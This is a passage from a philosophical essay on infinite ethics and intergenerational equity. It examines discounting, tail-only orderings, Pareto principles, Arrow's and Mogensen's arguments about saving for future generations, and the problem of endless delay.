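The best destructive plan therefore beats preservation at each of these discount rates and at any lower one. Lowering the rate only delays the destruction, whereas the long-run average and the long-run floor give every destructive plan the value 0.

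Irreversible risks raise the same issue. Suppose a risky policy gives each generation 1 until a collapse, after which every generation gets 0, and the chance of collapse is one in a thousand per generation. A safe policy gives every generation 0.9. With δ at 0.99, the risky policy has an expected discounted value of about 0.91, so it ranks above the safe one. But the collapse will eventually come with probability one, so the risky policy's long-run value is 0. In their own models of irreversible harm, Khan and Stinchcombe find that equal treatment leads to more cautious policies than discounting does, whatever the discount rate. They suggest asking "Should we discount at all?" instead of how much.

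In his 1975 Nobel lecture, which Lauwers quotes, Koopmans defended discounting by arguing that it only denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption that would require a great sacrifice from the present. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers points out that growth may be followed by decline, and that the "small sin" could then become a serious one. In the forest example, later generations lose what every generation before them had, rather than just missing an improvement.

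These examples count against discounting, but they do not show that early generations should have no weight. The catching-up criterion, which counts every generation's gains and losses, also favors preserving the forest. With n at 79, the total welfare from the destructive plan never exceeds 86.9, and the sustainable plan passes that total at generation 348 and stays ahead. When applied to expected welfare, the criterion also rejects the risky policy, whose expected total never exceeds 1,000.

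The case for giving a tail-only ordering its own role is stronger if the forest's permanence is valuable in itself, apart from the welfare each generation gets from it. Whether the forest lasts for ever does not depend on how much the first thousand generations enjoy it, so a measure of permanence should ignore their welfare. But permanence is only one value among several. A future in which the forest survives while the first thousand generations starve scores as well for permanence as one in which they flourish, yet it is surely worse overall. This supports the cautious claim about long-run value and counts against the bold one.

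The long-run average is a crude measure even of how long something lasts. It gives 0 both to a forest that survives for a billion years and then dies and to a forest that dies tomorrow. Most people who value forests for lasting would think a billion years far better than a day.

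## The objection that finite gains and losses count for nothing

Suppose a disease will keep the next thousand generations at welfare 0 and then die out, leaving everyone afterwards at 1, as in the delayed stream. A cure would give every generation 1 from the start, without making anyone worse off. A tail-only ordering ranks the future with the cure no higher than the future without it. The ranking would be the same if the disease lasted for a trillion generations, because misery that eventually ends does not change the tail.

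The cure makes nobody worse off, so a defender of the ordering cannot justify the tie by saying that the claims of later generations outweigh those of the first thousand. The cure also reduces inequality and helps the worst off, so egalitarians have as much reason to want it as utilitarians do.

Strong Pareto turns the complaint into an axiom, since it ranks a stream higher whenever some generations gain and none loses. A tail-only ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto ranks a stream higher if every generation gains one unit. But if the generations receive that gain one after another, the stream is exactly as good as the original after any finite number of them have gained. This is consistent, just as a line can have positive length although each point on it has length zero. The analogy is a weak defence, though, because each generation that moves from 0 to 1 gains a full unit of welfare,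 while a point has no length at all.

Critics also question whether tail-only orderings treat generations equally in any worthwhile sense. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) cites a traditional utilitarian maxim that "everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one". Tail-only orderings respect only the second half, because they give no weight to any single generation. Even discounting, which Ramsey condemned for giving less weight to later enjoyments, gives every generation some weight.

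### Infinitarian paralysis

An ordering that ignores finite gains also ignores any act whose effects eventually end. Bostrom describes a similar problem, "infinitarian paralysis", for a universe that contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, as modern cosmology suggests ours may. The total amounts of good and bad are then both infinite. In standard cardinal arithmetic, adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it the same. If we can help or harm only finitely many people, nothing we do changes either total, and preventing a genocide is no better than committing one. Bostrom thinks an ethical theory with this implication must be rejected.

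This argument is about infinite totals, not tails. Unlike a plain total, the long-run average distinguishes a constant 1 from a constant ½, so it avoids paralysis when an act has permanent effects, such as saving a forest for ever, but not when the effects are temporary. Bostrom observes that average welfare in an infinite world is just as hard for human beings to change as the total.

Other rankings avoid paralysis even for temporary effects. One of Bostrom's proposals uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. We can write each hyperreal as an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and changing finitely many terms doesn't change the hyperreal. If we use a stream's welfare levels as the sequence, however, the delayed stream has the same value as a constant stream of 1s, so the cure again makes no difference.

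Using the running totals as the sequence solves this problem, because a gain to one generation raises every total from then on. A stream that gives every generation 1 has running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on. If its value is ω, the delayed stream has the value ω − 1,000, and curing a single generation raises that to ω − 999.

Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds imply that if we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if nothing else existed. Whether paralysis follows therefore depends on how we rank infinite worlds, and a tail-only ordering is one of the rankings that lead to it.

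A defender could keep the tail-only ordering for futures but judge acts by the changes they cause. Bostrom discusses this "causal approach", under which we ought to provide the cure because it adds 1,000 units of welfare. The approach implies that we ought to do good even when the world is no better for it under the tail-only ordering. It also fails if there is any chance that our acts affect infinitely many people, because the expected value of the changes is then undefined. Anyone who adopts it also accepts that early welfare matters when we decide what to do.

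### Whether Pareto holds for infinite populations

The argument from strong Pareto assumes that the axiom applies to infinite populations, which some philosophers doubt. In 1995 Luc Van Liedekerke drew attention to a conflict between Pareto principles and neutrality about time. For example, raising the second generation in the alternating stream from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Strong Pareto ranks the new stream higher, but strong anonymity makes the two streams equally good, because both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s.

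Ng (1995), in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, replied that utilitarians need neutrality only for finitely many swaps. Each swap makes no difference, but the combined effect of infinitely many such swaps is indeterminate, so strong anonymity does not follow. Ng also thought the problem would not arise in practice, because the universe and its inhabitants have finite lifespans.

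Van Liedekerke's conflict between strong Pareto and strong anonymity is a weak defense of the long-run average, which violates both. Supporters of the long-run floor can appeal to the conflict, because the floor is strongly anonymous. However, strong Pareto is compatible with another kind of neutrality about infinite rearrangements. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* combines strong Pareto with the requirement that rearranging two streams in the same way preserve their ranking, though rearranging only one of them may still change it.

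Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero (2000) rejected even the weaker principle that a world is better if everyone in it is better off. They imagined a football team with infinitely many players, whose talent levels are ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... If a trainer raises every player by one level, the team has the same pattern of talent as before, so Hamkins and Montero concluded that it is no better.

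Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, reply that we must first decide whether players or positions matter. If each player improves and then takes over the position of the player who used to be one level higher, every position has the same talent as before, and Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that the team has not improved. But if the players stay where they are, every position improves, and so does the team.

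They defend strong Pareto with three principles about worlds that contain the same "locations", meaning the people, times or positions that have value:

- *Sum*: if two worlds have finite total values, the one with the higher total is better.
- *Loose Pareto*: a world with at least as much value at every location is at least as good.
- *Zero Independence*: adding the same values, location by location, to two worlds preserves their ranking.

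Suppose that only the first generation receives the cure. The improvement is (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), which Sum ranks above (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). If we add the delayed stream to both, Zero Independence implies that the stream with one cured generation is better than the delayed stream. By Loose Pareto, further gains cannot make the stream worse, so the result also holds for larger improvements. Sum, Zero Independence, Loose Pareto and transitivity therefore together imply strong Pareto.

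Hamkins and Montero accept Sum and Loose Pareto, so they disagree with Lauwers and Vallentyne about Zero Independence. Ranking streams by their long-run average satisfies Loose Pareto and Zero Independence but violates Sum, because it ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) equally. Since Hamkins and Montero accept Sum, even they, as critics of Pareto, would reject a tail-only ordering. Lauwers and Vallentyne acknowledge that their argument addresses only people who add up value in finite cases, and that one can consistently deny Zero Independence.

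Their principles lead to a rule that compares the total gains from moving from one stream to another with the total losses. If the gains are larger, the move is an improvement. If the two totals are finite and equal, the streams are equally good. If both totals are infinite, the rule does not rank the streams.

For example, moving from a constant ½ to (0, ¾, ⅝, 9/16, ...) takes ½ from the first generation and gives the others ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + ..., which adds up to ½, so the two streams tie. If the later gains are half as large, the new stream is worse than the constant ½. Ranking by limits makes all three streams equally good, because each has the limit ½.

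Pareto, the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall, faces a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) explores a conflict between Pareto and the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better. The cure's effects are certain, so this conflict is no reason to deny that it is an improvement.

### Which people to compare

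Pareto principles compare two futures location by location, so the ranking can depend on whether the locations are people or periods. In *Infinite utility*, Jonsson (2021) illustrates this with a case based on work by James Cain. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods. The first person has welfare −2 and then 4, the second has −8 and then 16, the third has −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life is good overall, but the totals for successive periods are −2, −4, −16, −64 and so on. Compared with a world in which everyone always has 0, this one is better for every person but worse in every period. The stream model avoids the problem by assuming that each generation lives for exactly one period.

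Pareto for particular people also has a drawback, which is that it does not compare the two futures. Like a climate policy, the cure would eventually change who is born, so nobody in the five-hundredth generation would be better off because of it. In *Pareto principles in infinite ethics*, Askell (2018) defends this version of Pareto and accepts that infinite worlds are very often incomparable.

Jonsson instead compares "people at times", matching whoever is born at a given date in one future with whoever is born at that date in the other. This follows Derek Parfit's view that whether a policy changes the identities of future people should make no moral difference. The cure is then an improvement for the first thousand generations, whoever belongs to them.

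A thought experiment of Askell's shows that Jonsson's version can conflict with Pareto for particular people. A freezer contains infinitely many embryos, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an island has room for one person at a time. Living conditions there give a person welfare 1 in odd periods and 2 in even periods. Suppose we plan to thaw each embryo in the period with its own number, but then move embryo 1 to period 2, delay the even-numbered embryos by two periods each, and bring embryos 3, 5, 7, ... forward by two periods each. The first person's welfare rises from 1 to 2, and everyone else's stays the same. Pareto for particular people therefore ranks the new schedule higher, although conditions on the island have not changed in any period. Jonsson finds it more plausible that the order of thawing does not matter.

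The neglect objection does not depend on who is right about this case. The two versions of Pareto can conflict only if infinitely many people change places, because when finitely many do, their total welfare is the same whether we add it up by person or by date.

### Breaking ties by early welfare

A defender of tail-only orderings can answer the objection by adding a tie-breaker. The resulting rule is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. It compares two streams by their long-run averages. If these are equal and the streams differ in only finitely many periods, the rule adds up the differences in those periods:

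$$u\succ v\iff \mu_\infty(u)>\mu_\infty(v)\ \text{ or }\ \Bigl[\mu_\infty(u)=\mu_\infty(v)\ \text{and}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-v_t)>0\Bigr],$$

where the streams coincide after period T. If the averages are equal and the sum is zero, the streams tie.

This rule favours the cure by 1,000 units and satisfies strong Pareto for all changes that affect finitely many generations. It also satisfies finite anonymity, because swapping two generations does not change the sum. The two-step procedure that Lauwers discusses has a similar structure, but discounting in the second step would give earlier generations more weight. The rule suits someone who holds only the weaker claim from the previous section, that a tail-only ordering measures long-run value, because it also counts early welfare.

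The tie-breaker makes the ordering incomplete. Consider a stream with 1 at the perfect squares and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0, the same as that of (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), but it differs from both in infinitely many periods. If the rule tied it with both, those two streams would tie with each other by transitivity, which contradicts the tie-breaker. The rule must therefore leave such pairs unranked or use a further principle to compare them. Summing the differences over all periods does not always produce a ranking. Bostrom compares a stream of zeros with one that repeats 1, −2, 1, whose running total cycles through 1, −1 and 0. Hyperreal values rank these two streams, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter.

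The rule also violates sup-norm continuity. It ranks a constant 1 above the delayed stream but a constant 0.999999999 below it, because the delayed stream has the higher average. No other tie-breaker could avoid this. By Sakai's argument, an ordering that always ranks a stream higher after a fixed gain in its tail can be continuous only if it ties all streams that share a tail.

The rule also cannot be represented by ordinary real numbers. For every level a between 0 and ½, the rule ranks (1, a, a, ...) above (a, a, a, ...) but below any constant stream higher than a. If each stream had a real number as its value, there would be a gap between the values of (a, a, a, ...) and (1, a, a, ...) for each a, and these gaps would not overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels a and only countably many fractions. Hyperreal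 values can represent these comparisons, because the infinite part of a value such as ω − 1,000 reflects the average and the finite part breaks ties.

Any long-run gain, however small, still outweighs any amount of early welfare, so the objection about sacrifice remains unanswered. This priority also makes the tie-breaker hard to use when outcomes are uncertain. In one of Bostrom's examples, the infinite parts are the same whatever happens, and the choice is between a sure gain of 2 and a gamble that adds 3 with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing. The ranking then depends on the finite parts, and the gamble is better if p is less than one third. But suppose that withholding the cure has one chance in 10¹⁵ of raising the long-run average by 0.01 and no other long-run effect. The expected average is then slightly higher without the cure, so the rule recommends letting a thousand generations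 suffer.

Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem and discusses it for another decision rule that uses finite values only to break ties. One reply is that such remote possibilities cancel out, because for every way an act might cause a permanent gain, there is an equally likely way it might cause a permanent loss. Bostrom answers that the probabilities would have to cancel exactly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond", which would be almost miraculous given how many vague hunches go into them.

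Treating small differences in the long-run average as ties does not work either, because the ranking can then go round in a circle. Suppose that a planner ignores differences below 0.001 and breaks ties by the total welfare of the first thousand generations. Three streams have these values:

| Stream | Long-run average | Total for the first thousand generations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5000 | 200 |
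| B | 0.5007 | 100 |
| C | 0.5014 | 0 |

A beats B and B beats C on early welfare, but C beats A because their averages differ by more than 0.001.

Bostrom also considers empirical assumptions that would make judgments about infinite prospects agree with ordinary morality. Perhaps a decent and prosperous society is more likely to have descendants who can create infinitely many good lives. The lexicographic rule would then probably recommend the cure, but only because healthy generations slightly improve the prospects for the tail, and the welfare of the thousand generations themselves would still not affect the decision.

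## The objection that early generations may be sacrificed

A tie-breaker ensures that the ordering favors the cure, but it doesn't protect early generations when harming them would permanently benefit later ones. Suppose a thousand generations at welfare 1 are followed by an endless series of generations at 0.5. A policy would reduce the first thousand to 0 and raise everyone after them to 0.501. Every tail-only ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto ranks the future with the policy higher.

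People who find this unacceptable may have different complaints in mind. The first is neglect, which is that the losses of the first thousand generations have no weight. The second is sacrifice, which is that even if early losses have weight, any lasting gain, however small, outweighs early losses of any size. The third is demandingness, which concerns the people who have to act. If morality requires us to bring about the best future we can, and we belong to the first generation, we must give up our own welfare.

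The complaints can arise separately. Withholding the cure neglects a thousand generations without sacrificing them to anyone, because nobody gains. If the first generation adopts a policy that harms generations 2 to 1,000, it sacrifices them but gives up nothing itself. And a ranking of futures implies no demands on anyone until we add a principle about what people must do.

### When a lasting gain repays an early loss

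Only rules that give early generations no weight neglect them, but adding up welfare without discounting can also permit their sacrifice. The policy lowers the total welfare of the first thousand generations by 1,000 units and then adds 0.001 units to each later generation. The gains offset the loss after another million generations, at generation 1,001,000, and after that the running total is higher with the policy than without it. The catching-up criterion therefore favours the policy too. If the loss were larger or the gain smaller, the total would take longer to catch up, but the criterion would still favour the policy.

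A tail-only ordering gives the same result without this calculation, so it does not show when later gains would offset the early losses. That date is useful to a planner. With 25-year generations, a million periods is 25 million years, and the planner can ask whether any policy's benefits would last that long.

Undiscounted totals sometimes favour sacrifice more than tail-only rules do. Suppose that everyone after the first generation has ½, and that reducing the first generation from 1 to 0 would give each later generation t an extra 0.1/t. These gains shrink towards zero (the hundredth generation gains only 0.001), but their sum grows without limit. From about generation 33,600 on, the sum exceeds the first generation's loss of 1, so the catching-up criterion favours the change. Ranking by limits, long-run floors or long-run averages produces a tie.

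Discounting permits sacrifice within limits. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first generation has 1 per cent of the total weight, so a lasting gain of slightly more than 0.01 to everyone else justifies reducing that generation from 1 to 0. But no gain could justify doing the same to the first thousand generations, because all later generations together have only 0.004 per cent of the weight. Someone who wants to limit sacrifice without discounting could turn to Hammond equity for the future, which requires such a trade only if the first generation remains better off than its successors.

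### Labouring for later generations

The complaint about sacrifice is much older than the theory of infinite streams. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to do "their toilsome labor only for the sake of the later", laying the foundations of a building that only the last generation will have the good fortune to live in. The nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen compared people who must live for the future to caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building.

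The early generations are important in both images, since the building would fall without them. The unfairness is that early generations make the sacrifices and later ones benefit. Later generations can do nothing for earlier ones in return, so the usual idea of justice as a fair exchange does not apply.

Van Liedekerke and Lauwers (1997), in *Sacrificing the Patrol*, observe that future people have no power over us and are not part of our moral community. It is also unclear how to represent them in an original position, the imagined agreement from which Rawls derived principles of justice. An impersonal standard, such as maximising total or average utility, avoids these problems because it gives everyone's utility the same weight, including that of our descendants.

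With infinitely many generations, however, impersonal standards can fail to protect even infinitely many people. Lauwers credits the 1997 article with showing that strong anonymity conflicts with a Pareto axiom even if welfare can only be 0 or 1. For example, if 99 of every 100 generations do well in a repeating stream, strong anonymity implies that the stream would be no worse if 98 of those 99 lost everything and nobody benefited.

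Rawls's own answer was a principle of just savings. The parties in the original position do not know which generation they belong to. They ask "how much they would be willing to save at each stage of advance", assuming that all other generations follow the same rule (quoted in Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*). Rawls thought this test could exclude extreme savings rates but could not fix a precise one. He thought the purpose of saving was to establish and maintain just institutions. On that view, a gain of 0.001 for people who already have such institutions would hardly justify ruining a thousand generations.

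The way the parties reason is what protects early generations; ignorance of one's own generation is not enough. If each party thought every generation equally likely and maximised expected welfare, the chance of belonging to the first thousand of infinitely many generations would be zero. The parties would in effect choose by the long-run average, and would accept the policy. Rawls's parties instead look for a rule they could accept whichever generation they turned out to belong to.

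### Arrow's argument from excessive saving

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the complaint as an argument for discounting in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). He begins with universalizability, the principle that moral judgements may distinguish between people only by morally relevant properties. Being born later does not seem to be such a property, so it seems to follow that we should treat all generations alike. Arrow finds this reasonable and then works out what it would require.

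In an economy with a constant output of perishable goods, nobody can save. If the first generation alone can now invest, and each unit it gives up produces α units in every later period, its loss is finite while infinitely many generations gain. Without discounting, any sacrifice is therefore an improvement. Giving up everything may not be best if marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. But whatever the first generation invests, short of its entire income, investing more would be better.

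One might object that an investment open to a single generation is artificial. Arrow replies that a sound ordering should apply to every physically possible set of options, but he also offers a second argument in which every generation can invest. Each unit of capital now produces α units of output per year, and whatever people do not consume becomes new capital. The utility of consuming c is

$$U(c)=\frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta},\qquad \theta>1,$$

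where a higher θ means that extra consumption matters less to people who already consume a lot. Ramsey had shown in 1928 that the best plan without discounting is to save a fraction 1/θ of income, however productive capital is.

Savings earn a return of α, so on the best path marginal utility, $c^{-\theta}$, must fall at the rate α. Otherwise people could do better by shifting some consumption to an earlier or later date. Consumption must therefore grow at the rate α/θ. If people save a fraction s of their income, capital and consumption both grow at the rate sα, so s must equal 1/θ.

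Arrow cites estimates that put θ at 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two thirds of income. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey had also remarked that the saving rate was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". Arrow concludes that we must discount later welfare to some extent, and tentatively suggests a rate of 1 per cent a year. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) describe him as accepting the case against equal treatment "perhaps rather reluctantly".

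In Arrow's own model, however, a rate of 1 per cent doesn't remove much of the strain. With a discount rate ρ, the same reasoning gives

$$s=\frac1\theta\Bigl(1-\frac{\rho}{\alpha}\Bigr).$$

If θ is 1.5 and capital earns 4 per cent, discounting at 1 per cent lowers the savings rate from 67 to 50 per cent. Lowering it to 20 per cent requires a discount rate of 2.8 per cent, which gives welfare a century from now about 6 per cent of the weight of welfare today. Someone who finds a savings rate of two thirds incredible will probably also object to 50 per cent, so the argument supports either much heavier discounting or some other limit on what we must save.

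In this model, any constant savings rate above zero makes consumption grow forever, and utility approaches its upper limit. A tail-only ordering therefore ranks saving 1 per cent and saving 99 per cent as equally good. It does not require the first generations to live in near-destitution, but it ranks a plan that makes them do so no lower than the others. Its fault in this case is that it neglects early generations, whereas the undiscounted total can be criticised for demanding too much of them.

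### A generation's extra weight for itself

Arrow did not think the case for discounting refuted the intuition that all generations should count alike. He ends by proposing that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight, as long as it treats all later generations equally. He quotes the first-century rabbi Hillel, who asked, "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" He also draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that morality allows people to favour their own interests to some degree.

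Each generation controls only its own saving, so it has to anticipate what its successors will do with the capital it leaves them. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had analysed this situation as a game in 1968. With utility functions like the one above, equilibrium saving follows the same path as it would under some constant discount rate, even though no generation discounts at a constant rate.

The effect on saving can be large. Suppose generations last 25 years, capital earns 4 per cent a year and θ is 1.5. If each generation gives its successors' welfare half the weight of its own, the equilibrium savings rate falls from 67 to about 53 per cent. If it gives them a tenth, the rate falls to about 22 per cent, which is within the range of actual countries' savings rates.

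This solution does not work for Arrow's first example, in which only one generation can invest. Even if that generation weights the welfare of each later generation at a millionth of its own, a fixed gain to each of infinitely many generations still exceeds any finite loss.

### Koopmans's two models

Koopmans's remark that discounting is "not a sin" also depends on a particular model. In the lecture where he made it, Koopmans (1975) considers a society that starts with little capital and grows richer until consumption levels off. The distant generations who miss a further gain because of discounting are therefore still better off than the earlier generations who would have had to consume less to provide it.

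In a model from the same lecture, discounting harms later generations. People depend on a resource that they can neither recycle nor replace, and when it runs out, human life ends. Without discounting, the best plan gives everyone who lives the same amount. With discounting, earlier people consume more, the resource runs out sooner, and some people who would otherwise have lived never do. Koopmans concludes that we cannot settle whether to discount, or by how much, without knowing what opportunities each generation will have.

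Every plan in this second model ends in the same endless series of zeros, so a tail-only ordering ranks them all equally. The ordering therefore neither protects early generations in the first model nor prevents them from taking too much in the second.

### Mogensen on the demands of the far future

Heavy demands can also arise when the future is finite. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, cites Bostrom's estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live if Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. He argues that philosophers have misunderstood how demanding utilitarianism is, because they have mostly asked what rich people owe to their poor contemporaries. If longtermists are right that the far future matters as much as its size suggests, utilitarianism may require us to help future people instead.

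Mogensen uses a growth model like Arrow's, in which a small constant risk of extinction replaces discounting. With θ equal to 1, a return of 4 per cent and an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent per period, people should save about 97 per cent of output. Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's later paper on the subject gives savings rates of 50 to 97.5 per cent for models without pure discounting.

Some defenders of utilitarianism blame its heavy demands on the state of the world. Elizabeth Ashford, for example, argues that extreme poverty puts us in a constant emergency, and that morality would otherwise be much less demanding. But in Mogensen's model there is no emergency, and everyone in a generation is equally rich. The demands arise because capital is productive, which is normally a good thing.

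Another common proposal is that nobody should have to do more because others do less than their share. Liam Murphy developed this idea for duties of beneficence, where it would reduce what a generous person must give to the poor when others refuse to help. But with saving, as Mogensen points out, other generations' failure to do their share reduces the demand on us instead of increasing it. The case for saving 97 per cent assumes that every later generation will also save, so that the investment keeps paying returns. If a later generation is going to consume the whole inheritance, we have much less reason to build it up.

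This also matters for the policy that sacrifices 1,000 units of welfare to add 0.001 to that of every later generation. Suppose each later generation has one chance in a thousand of ending the gain for good. The gain lasts about a thousand generations on average, so its expected total is about one unit, and an undiscounted utilitarian would reject the policy. The gain adds nothing to the long-run average, because it will end at some point with probability one. Sacrifices for a tiny lasting gain are therefore hard to justify, even under these rules, unless later generations can be trusted almost completely to preserve it.

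Mogensen also considers the burdens people bear because others comply with a theory, which he calls passive effects. David Sobel argued that objections to utilitarianism overlook these burdens, since a moral theory that lets the rich keep their money leaves the poor to suffer. This defence of utilitarianism is weaker when the intended beneficiaries live in the far future. Our choices affect who will be born, so people with worse lives in a neglected future would not have existed if we had done more. Meanwhile, the poor alive today lose help they would otherwise have received, so the people sacrificed to the future are not necessarily those who decide to make the sacrifice.

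### Whether aversion to inequality protects the early generations

One reply to this objection is that early generations are usually poorer than later ones, so anyone who cares about inequality will not ask them to sacrifice much. In the growth models, a higher θ represents greater concern about inequality. The economist Partha Dasgupta suggested values between 2 and 4, which reduce the savings rate in Mogensen's example from 97 per cent to between 49 and 24 per cent.

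Mogensen objects that this only moves the problem, because θ also determines what rich people owe to poor people alive today. If θ is 2 and one person consumes ten times as much as another, a pound is worth a hundred times more to the poorer person. The richer person should then give the poorer one a pound even if 98 per cent of it is lost on the way. If θ is 4, the pound is worth 10,000 times more to the poorer person, and almost any loss is acceptable.

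With infinitely many generations, this kind of inequality aversion means that later gains take longer to offset early losses, but they still do so eventually. Suppose a change would lower the welfare of the first thousand generations from 0.2 to 0.1 to raise that of every later generation from 0.9 to 0.901. If we add up unadjusted welfare, the gains offset the losses after 100,000 periods. We can give strong priority to the worse off by replacing each welfare level u with −1/u before adding. Each early generation then loses 5 units and each later one gains about 0.0012, so offsetting the losses takes about four million periods. The catching-up criterion, the long-run floor and the long-run average all still favour the change.

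Rules that weight generations by rank, with the most weight on the worst-off, do better at protecting early generations. The infimum falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the infimum rule rejects the change. Rank-discounted utilitarianism with a factor of 0.99 also rejects it, because the thousand poorest generations have nearly all the weight. But these rules protect early generations only while those generations are poorer than later ones. If climate change or the loss of a forest will make later generations poorer than present ones, aversion to inequality is a reason to ask more of people now.

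### Whether morality requires the best future

Derek Parfit suggested instead that morality may not require us to bring about the best outcome when doing so would demand too great a sacrifice from us. This reply separates what is good from what we must do, and it doesn't need discounting. Scheffler's version lets people multiply their own interests by a factor k when comparing them with other people's.

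Mogensen doubts that a reasonable k would be enough. On Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk of extinction by slightly more than one millionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a hundred million lives. You would be free to refuse to die for such a reduction only if you valued your own life more than a hundred million times as highly as a stranger's. If the future is infinite, no finite k excuses a generation from a sacrifice that brings everyone later a fixed gain. A fixed limit, such as a rule that morality never requires people to give up more than a tenth of their income for the future, would work better because it would apply however many people stood to benefit.

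Either kind of limit answers only the complaint about demandingness. Under a tail-only ordering, the future in which a thousand generations fall to 0 is still better than the one in which they stay at 1, even if nobody has a duty to choose it. Permission to refuse a sacrifice doesn't protect people from having one imposed on them. A government that may pursue the best outcome could still adopt the policy and harm generations 2 to 1,000. Ruling this out requires either a constraint on how we may treat others or a different ranking.

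### Consent and sharing

A sacrifice is easier to accept if the people making it agree to it. Those alive now can consent to saving more, but in the example 999 of the thousand generations are not yet born when the policy begins. Each later generation could decide for itself whether to continue the policy, but the benefits depend on all of them agreeing. Consent would remove the complaint that someone else imposed the loss, but it would not show that the loss doesn't matter. A ranking of streams cannot take consent into account, because a stream contains only information about how well each generation fares.

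Spreading the loss over more generations could do more for the early ones. The policy's losses total 1,000 units, or 0.001 for each of the first million generations. If those generations could share the losses equally, the first thousand would lose only 0.001 each, the next 999,000 would neither gain nor lose, and everyone after them would still gain 0.001. Later generations cannot send welfare back to earlier ones, but earlier generations can sometimes shift part of the loss forward by leaving less capital of other kinds.

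Undiscounted totals and tail-only orderings rank this arrangement exactly as high as the version that ruins the first thousand generations, so they give no reason to prefer it. Even an equal share of the sacrifice can be too large. In Arrow's growth model, every generation saves the same two thirds of its income, and he objects to asking this "of any one generation, or even of every generation."

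## Endless delay and the choice among paths

A planner who follows a tail-only ordering has no reason to act now if acting later leads to the same tail. Suppose every generation has welfare 1 until one starts a project, such as restoring a forest. The generation that starts it gets 0, and every later generation gets 2.

| Generation that starts | Stream | Long-run average | Total for the first ten generations |
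|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 2, 2, ... | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 2, ... | 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, ... | 2 | 14 |
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 | 10 |

Every starting date leads to the same tail of 2s, so a tail-only ordering ranks all the dates equally, even a start by the trillionth generation. Each generation can therefore leave the project to the next without making the future worse. But if every generation does this, the project never starts and everyone has 1. Any tail-only ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto ranks this future below every future in which the project starts.

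Running totals favour the earlier start. Moving the start from generation n to generation n + 1 gives the first of them an extra 1, costs the second 2 and changes nothing for anyone else. From generation n + 1 on, the running total is lower by 1, so the catching-up criterion recommends starting at once. Discounting does too, unless it is very heavy. The normalised discounted value of a start by generation n is

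$$1+\delta^{\,n-1}(2\delta-1),$$

which is highest at n = 1 whenever δ is above ½.

Sup-norm continuity does not prevent the drop from 2 to 1, because the stream remains at distance 1 from the constant stream of 1s no matter how late the start is.

### What each generation expects of the others

Whether the project ever starts depends on what the generations expect. Suppose that each cares only about the long-run average and correctly foresees what its successors would do. A generation that expected no later one to start the project would start it itself, because this would raise the average from 1 to 2. The delay can therefore be endless only if generation after generation wrongly expects a later one to act. But correct foresight does not limit how long the delay can last. If everyone knows that only the millionth generation, the two-millionth and so on would start the project, the first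 999,999 can all wait, and total welfare is then 999,999 units lower than with an immediate start.

If each generation breaks ties in favour of its own welfare, the generations' expectations about one another cannot all be correct. Each generation waits if it expects a later one to start, and starts if it expects that none will. If generation 5 would start, it must expect that no later generation would. But generation 6 would expect the same of its own successors and so would also start, which makes generation 5's expectation wrong. If no generation would start, generation 1 would have a reason to. Breaking ties by everyone's early welfare avoids this problem because it always favours starting at once.

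Foresight does not protect a long-run good that needs contributions from infinitely many generations. Suppose that every generation starts with a welfare of 1 and can give up 0.1 to raise the next one's welfare by 1. If all contribute, every generation after the first has 1.9. But a single contribution changes only two terms of the stream, so a tail-only ordering ranks the stream the same with or without it, whatever the other generations do. Nobody may contribute, then, even if every generation has correct foresight and each contribution would raise total welfare by 0.9.

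Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a similar puzzle about one person in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time, yet he wins nothing if he always says "0". They hold that Fred is irrational if he could have formed an intention to say "1" every time but didn't form it, and that none of his decisions was irrational if he lacked that ability.

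### When every delay is an improvement

Counting early welfare prevents endless delay only when delay loses more value than it gains. In *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), Peter Vallentyne imagines an agent who can produce one unit of value now or wait, then produce two units or wait, then three, and so on. Producing any amount ends the series, and an agent who always waits for more produces nothing. Aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one does not solve the problem. If five units are good enough, waiting at five is also good enough, because six will be available next, and the same argument applies at every later step.

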